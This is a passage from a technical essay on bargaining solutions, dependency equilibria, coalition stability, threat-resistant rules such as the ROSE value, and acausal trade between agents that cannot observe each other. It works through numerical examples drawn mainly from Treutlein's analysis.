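Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so *x′y′* can't be larger than *xy*. Conversely, the Nash solution maximises the sum with weights 1/*x* and 1/*y*. Multiplying both weights by *y* gives a price of *y*/*x*, at which both conditions hold. The original proof instead compares mixtures of outcomes, which is valid if the agents can choose such mixtures.

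However, the proof does not establish the balance that the market story suggests, in which the oranges Alice provides are worth as much as the apples Bob provides. The proof instead requires their gains to be equal in value after subtracting what each gave up. The two conditions agree in the original example because each agent gives up 3 to provide 4.

Suppose instead that Alice has to give up only 1 apple to make 4 oranges, while Bob still gives up 3 oranges to make 4 apples. At a price of 1, each wants to make the full switch, so the market clears when they exchange 4 oranges for 4 apples. Alice gains 3 and Bob gains 1. In the Nash solution, Alice still provides 4 oranges, but Bob makes only about 3.17 apples, giving up 2.38 oranges. The gains are then about 2.17 for Alice and 1.63 for Bob, and their product rises from 3 to 3.52. Bob thus gets some of the benefit of Alice's more efficient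 production, which she would keep in a market. Supply and demand therefore doesn't justify the Nash solution unless there is a separate reason for the gains to have equal value.

The two conditions are still a useful way to find the solution, particularly when weights alone are not enough. Oesterheld describes three players who can send each other pieces of cake:

| Player | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
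|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

He points out that no set of weights reliably benefits all three players. Unless there is a tie, maximizing the weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to one player and all the vanilla to another, so the third gets none. The paperclip and staple AIs had the same problem.

The Nash solution creates the necessary tie. If the two flavours trade one for one, player 1 gets about 2.42 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets 1.67 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest, 0.33 strawberry and 1.58 vanilla. At that rate, each player's gain is worth 11/12 of a cake. Requiring equal gains selects this division from those that tie.

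### If Bob is half as likely to exist

Counting agents separately, as the product does, is risky when they are only possible agents. Someone could describe Bob as two types, one with red hair and one with brown, and count his gain twice. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten avoided this in 1972, when they extended the Nash solution to agents who are unsure of each other's type. They made each type's prior probability an exponent on its gain. The rule is then to maximise

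*x*^*p* × *y*^*q*,

where *p* and *q* are the prior probabilities of Alice and Bob. If Bob's probability is split equally between two types with the same goal and the same options, the product contains *y*^(*q*/2) twice, which is the same as *y*^*q*. An agent therefore can't gain influence from a more detailed description. Treutlein adopts these exponents for agents in a large universe, and adds that they seem fair beforehand because a more probable type can expect to occupy more places.

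Suppose Alice and Bob start out equally probable, and then Bob's probability falls by half. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, so they can be 1 and ½. On the curve, *x* × √*y* is highest at about 8.31 apples and 4.68 oranges. Alice's gain rises from 1 to 1.31, and Bob's falls from 1 to 0.68.

Each agent's weight in the sum is now its exponent divided by its gain, which gives about 0.76 for Alice and 0.73 for Bob. The exchange rate has moved only from 1 to 1.04 oranges per apple, although Bob has lost about a third of his gain. His lower exponent reduces his weight, but his smaller gain raises it by nearly as much. The curve is also almost straight here, so a small change in the rate moves the outcome a long way.

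Multiplying Bob's utility by ½ would not have the same effect as the exponent, because changes of scale don't affect the Nash solution. The exponent also differs from a discount on what Bob provides. If Alice thinks Bob has only a 50% chance of existing, any apples he might make for her are worth half as much to her, and this discount changes the curve itself.

Harsanyi and Selten's argument covers two players, each of whom may be one of several types. Treutlein expects it to extend to many players but does not prove this. Treutlein also notes that fairness might call for other exponents, for instance if a type is common but contributes very little.

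### Why the agents should count equally

Without the symmetry axiom, the other four allow any positive exponents, even ones unrelated to probability. Every outcome on the apple curve that benefits both agents is then the solution for some pair of exponents, so the four axioms don't determine how Alice and Bob divide their gains. For example, if Alice's exponent is about 3.3 times Bob's, she gets 8.5 apples and he gets 4.48 oranges.

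Critics of bargaining theories of justice have argued that this makes symmetry a substantive assumption, one that rationality doesn't require. Suppose Alice and Bob each demand a gain without talking. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gains anything. If Alice expects Bob to demand 0.48 oranges, her best demand is 1.5 apples. If Bob expects her to demand 1.5 apples, his best demand is 0.48 oranges. The same is true of every other division on the curve. Rational agents therefore have a reason to make matching demands, but their rationality doesn't determine which ones.

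The symmetry axiom also treats agents alike even if one of them contributes far more. As Treutlein points out, it depends only on the payoffs that the group can achieve. The apple curve would have the same solution if Alice did nearly all the work, as long as the disagreement point stayed the same.

Models of negotiation give some support to the Nash solution. In the best-known model, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two agents take turns making offers. If each rejection carries a small risk that talks will break down, the agreed outcome approaches the Nash solution as that risk approaches zero. But if the agents want to settle quickly because they are impatient instead, the more patient agent gets more. Equal shares therefore depend on the agents having equally strong bargaining positions, and it isn't clear what patience would mean for agents who never exchange offers.

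A better defence of symmetry starts from the fact that the agents can't talk to each other. They need a focal point, an outcome that each can expect the other to pick because it stands out. (Focal points are also called Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1959 that game theory should abandon symmetry.) Treutlein suggests the Nash solution could play this role because it is simple, follows from plausible axioms and is likely to occur to other agents who study bargaining.

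This reply is somewhat persuasive when the agents are superrational. If Alice chooses exponents that favour herself, Bob can reason the same way and favour himself, so her choice fails for the same reason as the biased weights of the ten civilisations. Symmetry is then a practical way to match a stranger's choice, whether or not it is fair.

The reply is weaker as an argument for Nash over Kalai and Smorodinsky, whose solution is also symmetric. Treutlein consistently found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on theirs in Google Scholar searches, but admits that this may be partly because Nash was more famous and published first. Neither fact would influence a civilisation that had never heard of him. Treutlein also says that the claim that others will find the same axioms is a judgement of psychological plausibility.

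Even agents who both pick the Nash solution may need another focal point to decide who does what. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents each choose how much utility to provide to each of them, subject to a total of 1. The Nash solution gives both agents 1. They can reach it if each provides 0.5 to both, or if each provides 2 to itself and takes 1 from the other. If they follow different plans, the agent following the second gets 2.5 and the other gets −0.5, which is worse than no deal. The equal split is the obvious choice here. Treutlein expects the problem to be rare, because it arises only if both agents can trade one goal for the other at exactly the same constant rate.

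## Three agents, two of whom could do better alone

Suppose Alice and Bob settle on 8 apples and 5 oranges. If Bob carries out his part and Alice doesn't, she gets 11 apples. The agreement therefore fails game theorists' usual test, which is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, because Alice does better by changing only her own strategy. Every compromise in which agents make sacrifices for strangers fails this test for the same reason. Treutlein shows that if each player's utility is the sum of what the players separately provide, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own goals.

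That test assumes that Alice's choice is no evidence about Bob's, which superrational agents deny. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) describes a test without this assumption. In a dependency equilibrium, each action that a player might take maximizes that player's expected utility, given what the action implies about the others' actions.

### When one agent leaves

In one prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both players are certain they will act alike, with a 99% chance that both cooperate and a 1% chance that both defect. Each player then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. This isn't quite an equilibrium, because each player still has a 1% chance of defecting, which is the worse action. But as the 1% shrinks towards zero, these expectations don't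 change, and in the limit both players certainly cooperate. Spohn's definition uses limits like this because the expectation given an action is undefined when that action has no chance of happening.

The economist Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an older concept, also allows the players' choices to depend on each other. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own action. But each player decides whether to obey by treating the other's behaviour as fixed, so both still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

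Spohn at first put the idea aside because it seemed to make each player's choice depend causally on the other's, but he came to think that a common cause could link the two choices instead. In a later paper, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals whose long joint career has shaped their beliefs about each other. Distant civilisations have no such history, but Treutlein suggests that the similarity of their reasoning could link their choices in the same way.

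The test excludes some compromises. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be either of two types. A player can give 2 to every player, or 3 to each player of its own type and nothing to the others. Assume that players of the same type always act alike. With two players, each expects 4 if both compromise and 4.5 if both are selfish, so compromise is not a dependency equilibrium. With ten players, each expects 20 from compromise and 16.5 from selfishness, so compromise is a dependency equilibrium.

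The test accepts too many plans. Treutlein proves that any plan is a dependency equilibrium if it gives everyone at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. (Spohn had proved this for two players.) In the proof, every player believes that if it departs from the plan, the others will play the Nash equilibrium. A player that departs can then expect at most its payoff in that equilibrium, and the plan gives it at least that much. Every division between 7 and 8.94 apples therefore passes, and so does any plan worth at least 1.9 per planet to each of the ten civilisations.

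Lopsided and wasteful outcomes can also be dependency equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose three results are equally likely: both players cooperate, both defect, or only Bob cooperates. Alice expects 2 whichever action she takes, and Bob expects 1 whichever he takes, so neither has a reason to change. Spohn and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If each is sure that the other will choose the opposite of whatever it chooses, both expect nothing from either option, and this is also a dependency equilibrium. The only lower limit they found is that no player can expect less than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

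With ten players who have two options each, a belief about what everyone will do consists of 1,024 probabilities. If every option remains possible, only 11 equations constrain those probabilities. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes the Nash equilibria of a typical game as isolated points and its dependency equilibria as a set of many dimensions. Spohn and colleagues leave open how players should choose among the dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium therefore shows that a compromise is consistent with everyone's beliefs, but it gives little reason to expect that compromise rather than another.

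### When two leave together

A compromise that no single agent wants to leave may still lose a group. In an example of Treutlein's, three players each choose whom to help:

| | Own goal | Narrow help | Broad help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 provides | 3 to itself | 2.5 each to players 1 and 2 | 2 to each player |
| Player 2 provides | 3 to itself | 2.5 each to players 1 and 2 | 2 to each player |
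| Player 3 provides | 3 to itself | 0.5 each to players 1 and 2 | 0.5 each to players 1 and 2 |

If everyone pursues their own goal, each gets 3. Starting from there, the Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Players 1 and 2 put two thirds of their effort into broad help and one third into narrow help, while player 3 keeps working for itself. Player 3 gains twice as much as either of the others because they can help it a lot while losing little. When either player 1 or player 2 switches from narrow to broad help, players 1 and 2 each lose 0.5 and player 3 gains 2.

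But if players 1 and 2 give only narrow help, they get 5 each whatever player 3 does, so both would rather leave. An outcome is in the core if no group can leave and get more for every member. The Nash solution here is not in the core, and neither is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which also gives player 3 the largest gain. An outcome that gives 5 to each of players 1 and 2 and leaves player 3 with its original 3 is in the core.

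Players 1 and 2 can leave the three-way compromise without meeting. If they reason alike, player 1's decision to ignore player 3 is evidence that player 2 will do the same. Similar reasoning lets strangers cooperate, but it also lets some of them cooperate without the rest, as in the smaller circles of civilisations. Treutlein points out that this makes the scheme harder to carry out, because agents may have to guess which group the others have in mind.

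Whether any outcome is stable depends on how the players outside a group respond to it. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each do one of three things:

- pursue its own goal, which gives 5 to itself and, as a side effect, 5 to player 3;
- give 4 each to players 1 and 2, and nothing to player 3;
- give 3 each to players 1 and 2, and 6 to player 3.

Player 3's only useful action gives itself 5.

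| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Help all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Help only each other | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Players 1 and 2 might share a goal that they could pursue instead of their separate ones. Player 3 happens to benefit from their separate goals, so it loses 10 when players 1 and 2 cooperate.

Suppose that any player who leaves expects the others to go back to pursuing their own goals, as in the Nash equilibrium. Player 3 then expects 15 from leaving, so it rejects anything less. But an outcome that gives player 3 at least 15 leaves players 1 and 2 with at most about 12.7 between them. They would both rather leave together and take 8 each, unless one of them already has at least 8, in which case the other has less than the 5 it could get alone. Someone always wants to leave, so the core is empty.

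Treutlein proves that a stable outcome exists under two conditions. The first is that utilities add up across worlds, as they do for someone who cares about total welfare but not for someone who cares about average welfare. The second is that agents who leave expect each outsider to take the action that is worst for the leavers, among the actions that belong to a Pareto-optimal plan for some group. In the example, player 3 then expects players 1 and 2 to help only each other if it leaves. It would get 5, so the outcome with 8, 8 and 5 is stable.

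The second condition allows outsiders to neglect those who leave, but it excludes actions that serve only to punish them. It still assumes that the leavers are very pessimistic, and the stability depends on that assumption. If player 3 thought the others would return to their own goals, it would give up its 5 and leave.

### What would happen without a deal

Bargaining solutions measure gains from a disagreement point, which so far has been the outcome when each agent pursues its own goal. In the last example, this outcome gives the players 5, 5 and 15. With this disagreement point, the Nash solution has everyone help all three players, which gives them 6, 6 and 17, but players 1 and 2 would leave this agreement. No outcome that gives player 3 at least 15 is stable, which Treutlein sees as a strong argument against this disagreement point.

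Treutlein's alternative gives each player the best it could get alone if the others responded as the stability proof assumes. That makes the disagreement point 5 for everyone. The Nash solution from this point gives 7, 7 and 11, so players 1 and 2 would still leave to get 8 each, although Treutlein presents the alternative as a way to reach a stable solution. In the earlier example, the alternative is still 3 for everyone, so it leads to the same unstable division. The alternative ensures only that some stable outcome gives everyone at least as much as they would get without a deal. Treutlein notes that starting from an outcome already in the core would guarantee stability, but no change from such an outcome could benefit everyone, so there would be nothing to bargain over.

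John Nash proposed a third disagreement point in 1953. Each player first chooses what it will do if there is no deal, knowing that the bargaining solution will start from those choices. The result is the threat point. Treutlein shows what it can do in a prisoner's dilemma where player 2 has an extra action that punishes player 1. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 punishes |
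|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If mutual defection is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is mutual cooperation, with 4 for each player. If player 2 instead threatens to punish, player 1's best fallback is still to defect, so the threat point is −3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Compared with mutual defection, carrying out the threat would lower player 2's payoff by only 1 and player 1's by 6. The product of the gains from this threat point is highest when player 1 gains 5.5 and player 2 gains 2.75. This leaves player 1 with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from mutual defection, and player 2 with 4.75. They reach these payoffs when player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates a quarter of the time and otherwise defects.

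This deal is also a dependency equilibrium, because 2.5 is better than −3 for player 1 if it believes that its refusal would go together with punishment. Treutlein still doubts that threats should count. Player 2 must be able to commit to an action it would rather not take, and it seems reasonable for a rational player 1 to refuse to give in.

For agents who never negotiate, there are no talks to break down. The nearest thing to "no deal" is what an agent believes the others will do if it doesn't take part, and each of the three disagreement points corresponds to a different belief:

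- They will pursue their own goals. This fits superrational reasoning best, because an agent that refuses has evidence that others like it refuse too.
- They will compromise without the agent. This makes sense if they resemble one another more than they resemble the agent that stays out.
- They will punish it. This is hard to justify for strangers who cannot see who took part, though it is less far-fetched if they can predict one another in detail.

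The choice of default also determines what counts as a threat. If player 3's default is 15, the other two harm it by helping only each other, but if its default is 5, they benefit it whenever they include it.

### Taking the profit out of threats

Treutlein suggests that later work might use the ROSE value, a rule that Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, devised in 2022 to resist threats. It modifies the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, an older rule for players who can pay each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an earlier post in Diffractor's series, explains that the CoCo value sets payoffs by having each side try to maximise its own utility minus the other side's, so hurting the other side is as good as helping oneself.

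Suppose that only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. He has three actions:

| Bob's action | Bob gets | Alice gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| Y | $3 | $5 | $8 |
| Z | $0 | −$20 | −$20 |

Under both rules, Bob does Y and Alice pays him. The CoCo value sets Alice's payment by equally splitting the gain over a fallback, which is the action that puts Bob furthest ahead of Alice. Without Z, the fallback is X, and Bob ends with $6 and Alice with $2. When Z is available, it becomes the fallback, and Bob ends with $14 and Alice loses $6, even though Bob would never want to do Z for its own sake.

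Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to make Y as good for him as his own favourite, X. She pays $1 and both end with $4, whether or not Z exists. For games like this one, Diffractor proved that no other rule meets five conditions:

1. Nobody gets less than they could guarantee themselves.
2. The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
3. Duplicate actions make no difference.
4. Bob never gains by losing actions.
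5. Giving Bob a costless way to destroy payoffs changes nothing.

The proof starts from a simpler game in which Bob can do Y or press a button that pays each of them $4. Bob can guarantee himself $4, and so can Alice by refusing to pay, so each must get exactly that. Next, Bob gains the ability to destroy any amount of either payoff at no cost. The fifth condition implies that the answer stays the same. Adding X and Z changes nothing, because Bob could already produce them by pressing the button and destroying some of the money. Finally, Bob loses the button and the ability to destroy payoffs, which leaves X, Y and Z. Losing these options can't benefit Bob, but he can still guarantee himself $4 by doing X. He therefore gets $4, and Alice gets the rest of the $8.

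When both players can act, player 1's ROSE value is

½M + ½(S₁ − S₂),

where M is the highest total payoff. S₁ is the most that player 1 could get by moving first against an opponent who simply maximises its own payoff. Player 1 would pay this opponent just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead. S₂ is the same for player 2. An action that only hurts the opponent doesn't raise S₁, because it lowers the total and the opponent's own best payoff by the same amount.

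Agents in separate worlds can't pay each other, so Diffractor uses the weights of a compromise utility function as an exchange rate. Diffractor starts with a Pareto-optimal outcome and the weights that would select it, treats the weighted utilities as money, and calculates what each agent should receive. The outcome is a solution if it already gives each agent that amount. But a game can have several solutions, and agents who never meet may pick different ones.

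Agents can still profit from some threats. If an action would earn Bob $10 and cost Alice $100, he can collect $10 for not doing it. A commenter thought this perfectly reasonable, since Bob is giving up $10. Diffractor was less satisfied, because the rule doesn't reliably exclude threats that depend on what the other player does. Diffractor later reported a candidate that provably avoids this problem but still needed a lot of work.

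Another commenter worried about a baker who has spent $1 on ingredients. Once the bread is baked, the baker can only sell it or throw it away, so under the ROSE value, the baker gets about a cent for it. If the baker and the customer had agreed on a price before the baking, the customer would have had to pay just over $1. If the customer had only a 50% chance of wanting bread and paid only when they wanted it, the price could be just over $2. Updateless agents would use the earlier calculation, because they judge the deal from before the money was spent.

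The Center on Long-Term Risk has since taken up a different approach. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* concerns changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Roughly, the agents reduce the damage from conflict but commit to bargain as if the damage were unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma with punishment, the players might agree that if they fail to reach a deal, both will defect and neither will punish. Failure would then leave them with 3 each instead of −3 and 2. They don't have to share an idea of what is fair, but they need commitments that depend on each other's, which is hard for agents who can neither meet nor predict one another. Since they still bargain as if the punishment were real, a successful deal gives player 1 the same 2.5 as before.

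## Two agents who cannot check that the other exists

Agents in separate worlds can compromise only if each has some idea of what the other wants and how likely it is to help in return. Suppose A and B never observe each other. A's beliefs about B, including the belief that B exists, must then come from A's prior and A's reasoning.

### Predicting a program from its code

The best-established results about prediction concern programs that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes three families of these programs. Programs in the simplest family cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, while those in the remaining two try to predict what the other program will do.

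One family relies on proof. FairBot, a program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only true things about what the programs do.

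FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version that stops at a fixed proof length. Two copies of this version still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

Programs in the third family run the other program instead of proving things about it, which may be the only option if the other program is a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If the opponent works the same way, the simulations can nest, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates immediately. If the chance of that is 5% in each run,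 the chain takes 20 runs on average. With three players, each run would start 1.9 others on average, so the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues have each program draw a random number of rounds and simulate all the others as if they were at earlier rounds, which limits the depth.

These methods all assume that A has B's code, but nobody has sent it to A. A can write down and study programs that B might be, but it needs a reason to choose one over another.

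### Guessing what strangers want

LessWrong's entry *Acausal trade* describes deals in which each agent predicts what the other wants and does it, with no contact and possibly no direct evidence that the other exists. It suggests that an agent could infer from general facts that it has potential partners. For example, intelligence helps with almost any goal, so other intelligent agents probably exist somewhere. The agent would then do favours for many possible partners, and put more effort into those more likely to exist.

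In the entry's example, one agent values time and another values space. If the agent that values time finds itself in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it can do little for its own goal, so it works for the other agent's goal instead, provided that the other agent would do the same in the reverse situation.

Commenters on the post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* doubted that an agent could get this far. One objected that A knows only what it can deduce about B from a general model of the universe, and that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe. Some of those agents would want the opposite of what B wants. Another compared the problem to Pascal's wager, which ignores the rival gods who might punish someone for believing in the wrong one. This is a strong objection to dealing with one particular stranger, because A has no reason to favour B over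 an equally likely agent that wants B to fail.

This objection is weaker against a proposal to look for goals and norms that most agents would accept, rather than for individual partners. Opposite demands then largely cancel out, leaving whatever many agents have in common. One suggested norm is respect for boundaries, since agents of many kinds may want others to ask before entering their homes or planets. Few, by contrast, will care about current fashions on Earth. On this view, moral philosophers have long been doing something similar when they ask what any reflective being should do.

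Such reasoning can refer to itself without going on forever. Let *x* be "everyone supports this norm", and suppose it is provable that everyone will support the norm if they can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x*". A result called Payor's lemma shows that *x* follows:

1. If *x* is provable, so is the weaker claim "if *x* is provable, then *x*".
2. By assumption, a proof of that claim leads everyone to support the norm. So if *x* is provable, then *x*.
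3. Steps 1 and 2 have just proved the claim that everyone was looking for, so everyone supports the norm.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that everyone follows the rule, and A would still have to establish that agents whose code it has never seen do so. As with the ten civilisations, A may be able to infer from its own reasoning how agents similar to it decide, but not how many there are or what they want.

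### Agents that nobody expects

If A is unusual, even a perfect estimate of the population may not help it. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade: being unusual*, points out that A can't inform anyone that it exists. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a tenth of all agents share A's values, and a 99% chance that none do. Strangers then expect one agent in a thousand to have those values, and they will do little for them. A can rule out the 99% because it exists, so it expects one agent in ten to share its values. But only agents like A can make this update, and they have the same goal already. (An updateless A would keep using the strangers' figure.)

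Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a population whose members all have the same goal and put one member in charge of everything. This dictator happens to make decisions in a way that is unconnected to how everyone else makes them. Strangers can't foresee that, so the dictator can refuse to help them without changing how they treat the population. The population couldn't plan to benefit in this way, because strangers could foresee a planned dictator. If every agent is unusual enough, there may be no trade at all.

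### How doubt reduces the gains

Treutlein calculates how much agents still trade when they doubt that their partners exist. The model has a very large population with two types of agent, and every agent has one unit of resources to divide between the two types' goals. Spending *r* units on a goal produces √*r* units of utility, so returns diminish. Each agent believes that a share *p* of the other agents belong to the opposite type.

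Suppose that everyone spends a share *s* on the other type's goal and the rest on their own. Agents of A's own type then produce √(1 − *s*) each for A's goal, and agents of the other type produce √*s* each. Per agent in the population, A expects

(1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*) + *p*√*s*.

This is highest when moving a little more from one goal to the other makes no difference, which happens when (1 − *p*)/√(1 − *s*) = *p*/√*s*. Squaring and rearranging gives

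*s* = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

The types are mirror images, so the Nash bargaining solution is the same plan. A expects 1 − *p* without trade and √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) with the best plan.

| Believed share of the other type | Resources given to the other goal | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein calculates the share of A's expected utility that comes from the other type. With square-root returns, this equals the share of resources.

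Halving *p* from 50% to 25% cuts the gain to about an eighth of what it was. If everyone kept to the even split, each type would expect about 0.71, less than the 0.75 it would get without trade, so both types have to give less. A now expects half as many agents of the other type, and each of them produces only 0.32 units for A's goal instead of 0.71, which Armstrong called a "double decrease".

In a simpler case, A can raise B's utility by *x* by giving up *x*²/2 of its own, and B can do the same for A. If both certainly exist, each should give 1, which leaves each with a net gain of 0.5. If each thinks that the other exists with probability *q*, each should give only until its marginal loss, *x*, reaches *q*. Each then gives *q*, loses *q*²/2, and expects to receive *q* with probability *q*. The expected gain is *q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2, so halving the probability divides the gain by four.

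Having fewer partners reduces A's gain less if A is sure that the remaining ones exist. With ten partners like B that A is certain exist, A could make the same deal with each and gain 5 in total. With five, it would gain 2.5. The gain would fall faster than the number of partners only if A had to give up less to serve several partners' goals together than to serve them one at a time.

A's certainty about itself also matters when there are few agents. In Treutlein's three-player example, each player thinks the others are each equally likely to be of either type, so it expects two agents of its own type, including itself, and one of the other. The best plan gives only 20% to the other goal, for a gain of about 12%. In a large population, one agent's own output hardly affects the total, so the split would be even.

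Doubts about how strangers reason have the same effect as doubts about whether they exist, so a civilisation could be confident that strangers exist and still have little reason to help them. Like humanity in the earlier case, A may reason most like agents who share its values, as DiGiovanni argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). Treutlein shows, in a simple version of the model, that lowering the weight on a type is equivalent to believing that some of its members don't cooperate. Suppose *p* is 40%, and all agents of A's own type reason as A does, but only a third of the other type do. The weights of the two types are then 60% and about 13%. The best plan gives 4.7% to the other goal instead of 31%, and the gain falls from 20% to 2.4%.

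### When a small share is worth nearly as much as a large one

The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. With constant returns, agents in this model would gain nothing from compromising, even with an equal mix of types. With logarithmic returns, where *r* units are worth log *r*, returns diminish much faster, and the best plan gives the other goal exactly the share *p*. An agent that thinks 10% of the others are of the other type then gives that type's goal 10% instead of 1.2%.

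Gains also hold up better, especially if each agent has a lot to divide:

| Believed share of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns, 100 units | Gain with logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

On a logarithmic scale, a tenth of a billion units is worth eight ninths as much as the whole billion. A therefore loses little if agents of the other type reduce their help from a half to a tenth of their resources. The second decrease becomes very small, and most of the remaining loss comes from having fewer partners. Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where reaching some deal matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it.

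Either kind of return could be realistic for some goals. Someone who wants a few species or works of art to survive may get most of what they want from a small fraction of the universe. But twice the resources may be almost twice as good for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, so they would gain little from this sort of trade.

### Before and after learning one's own type

In these calculations, *p* is what an agent believes after updating on its own type. Treutlein gives both types the same prior weight, so a player that doesn't know its type thinks each is equally likely. Learning its type makes it think others are more likely to share that type, which is why *p* can be below 50%. An updateless agent ignores that evidence, but whether updateless agents with a 50/50 prior divide their resources equally still depends on which worlds count in their utility functions.

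Suppose there are three possible worlds, with prior probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A lives alone in the first, B lives alone in the second, and both exist in the third but can't observe each other. Each agent has one unit of resources and square-root returns, and gives a share *s* of its resources to the other's goal.

If A updates on its existence, it rules out the world with only B. The chance that B exists is then 1/5 divided by 3/5, or one third, so A wants to maximise

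√(1 − *s*) + ⅓√*s*.

The best share is 10%. The weights are in a three-to-one ratio, as they were in the large population when *p* was 25%.

Now suppose that A is updateless, but its utility function counts only worlds where A exists. By the prior, its expected utility is

(3/5)√(1 − *s*) + (1/5)√*s*.

This is the previous formula multiplied by 3/5, so the best share is still 10%. Adding B's utility function doesn't change this, because it is symmetric to A's. A's gift to B has value only in the world that contains them both, and refusing to update doesn't make that world more probable relative to the world where A is alone.

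The even split returns only if A's utility function also counts the world where A is absent. B might spend resources on A's goal there, which adds (2/5)√*s* to A's expected utility. The total becomes

(3/5)√(1 − *s*) + (3/5)√*s*,

which is highest when *s* is 50%.

| | Utility counts only worlds with one's own type | Utility counts every world |
|---|---|---|
| Agent updates on its own type | 10% | 10% |
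| Agent does not update | 10% | 50% |

The even split therefore requires A to be updateless and to have a nosy utility function, meaning one that cares about worlds other than its own. If A gave half weight to the world where it doesn't exist, the best share would be 31%. Under the prior, a nosy A expects 41% more from the even split than from no trade. But an A that knows it exists and doesn't care about the world where it doesn't would expect only 0.94 from the even split, compared with 1 from keeping everything. Whether such an A should still ignore the knowledge that it exists is a separate dispute.

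Treutlein works with updated beliefs throughout and uses the prior only to set the exponents in the Nash product. Another example isolates the prior's effect. In it, three quarters of agents are expected to be of a common type and one quarter of a rare type, and no agent's type is evidence about anyone else's. Common and rare agents therefore have the same beliefs about the others after updating.

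Without trade, the common type expects 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. An even split would give each about 0.71, so the common type would refuse it. The Nash solution with exponents of ¾ and ¼ gives them about 0.92 and 0.39. Under this solution, every agent, common or rare, spends about 85% of its resources on the common type's goal and 15% on the rare type's. A rare agent spends most of its resources on the other type's goal, but its own goal still gains by more than half because the many common agents each contribute a little to it.

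Rarity therefore hinders trade less than each type's belief that most agents are like itself. In the earlier case with *p* at 25%, both types were equally common under the prior, yet each gave only 10% and gained 5.4%.

All of this assumes that the two types start from the same prior. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail completely. A and B can't exchange messages or compare priors, and if B's prior gives almost no weight to worlds like A's, B has almost no reason to help A.

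## Agents in simple worlds and agents in complicated ones

The examples so far specified the probabilities of the possible worlds, but an agent that gives some weight to every possible world needs a rule for assigning the weights. The usual rule is a simplicity prior, which favours worlds with short descriptions. A world whose shortest program has *K* bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, which is the chance that a string of coin tosses, used as a computer's input, begins with that program. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* defines the full weight as the sum of the contributions from all programs that give the same output. This sum is within a constant factor of the shortest program's contribution.

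Suppose A lives in a world with a 10-bit program and B in one with a 15-bit program, and each cares only about its own world. A can give up 1 unit of utility, and a reliable predictor in B's world gives B *g* units if A would do so. If the compromise utility function counts both agents' units equally, a policy of giving changes its expected value by

−2⁻¹⁰ + *g* × 2⁻¹⁵.

This is positive only if *g* is more than 32, because A's world has 32 times the weight of B's. With the roles reversed, B should give up 1 for any benefit to A above 1/32.

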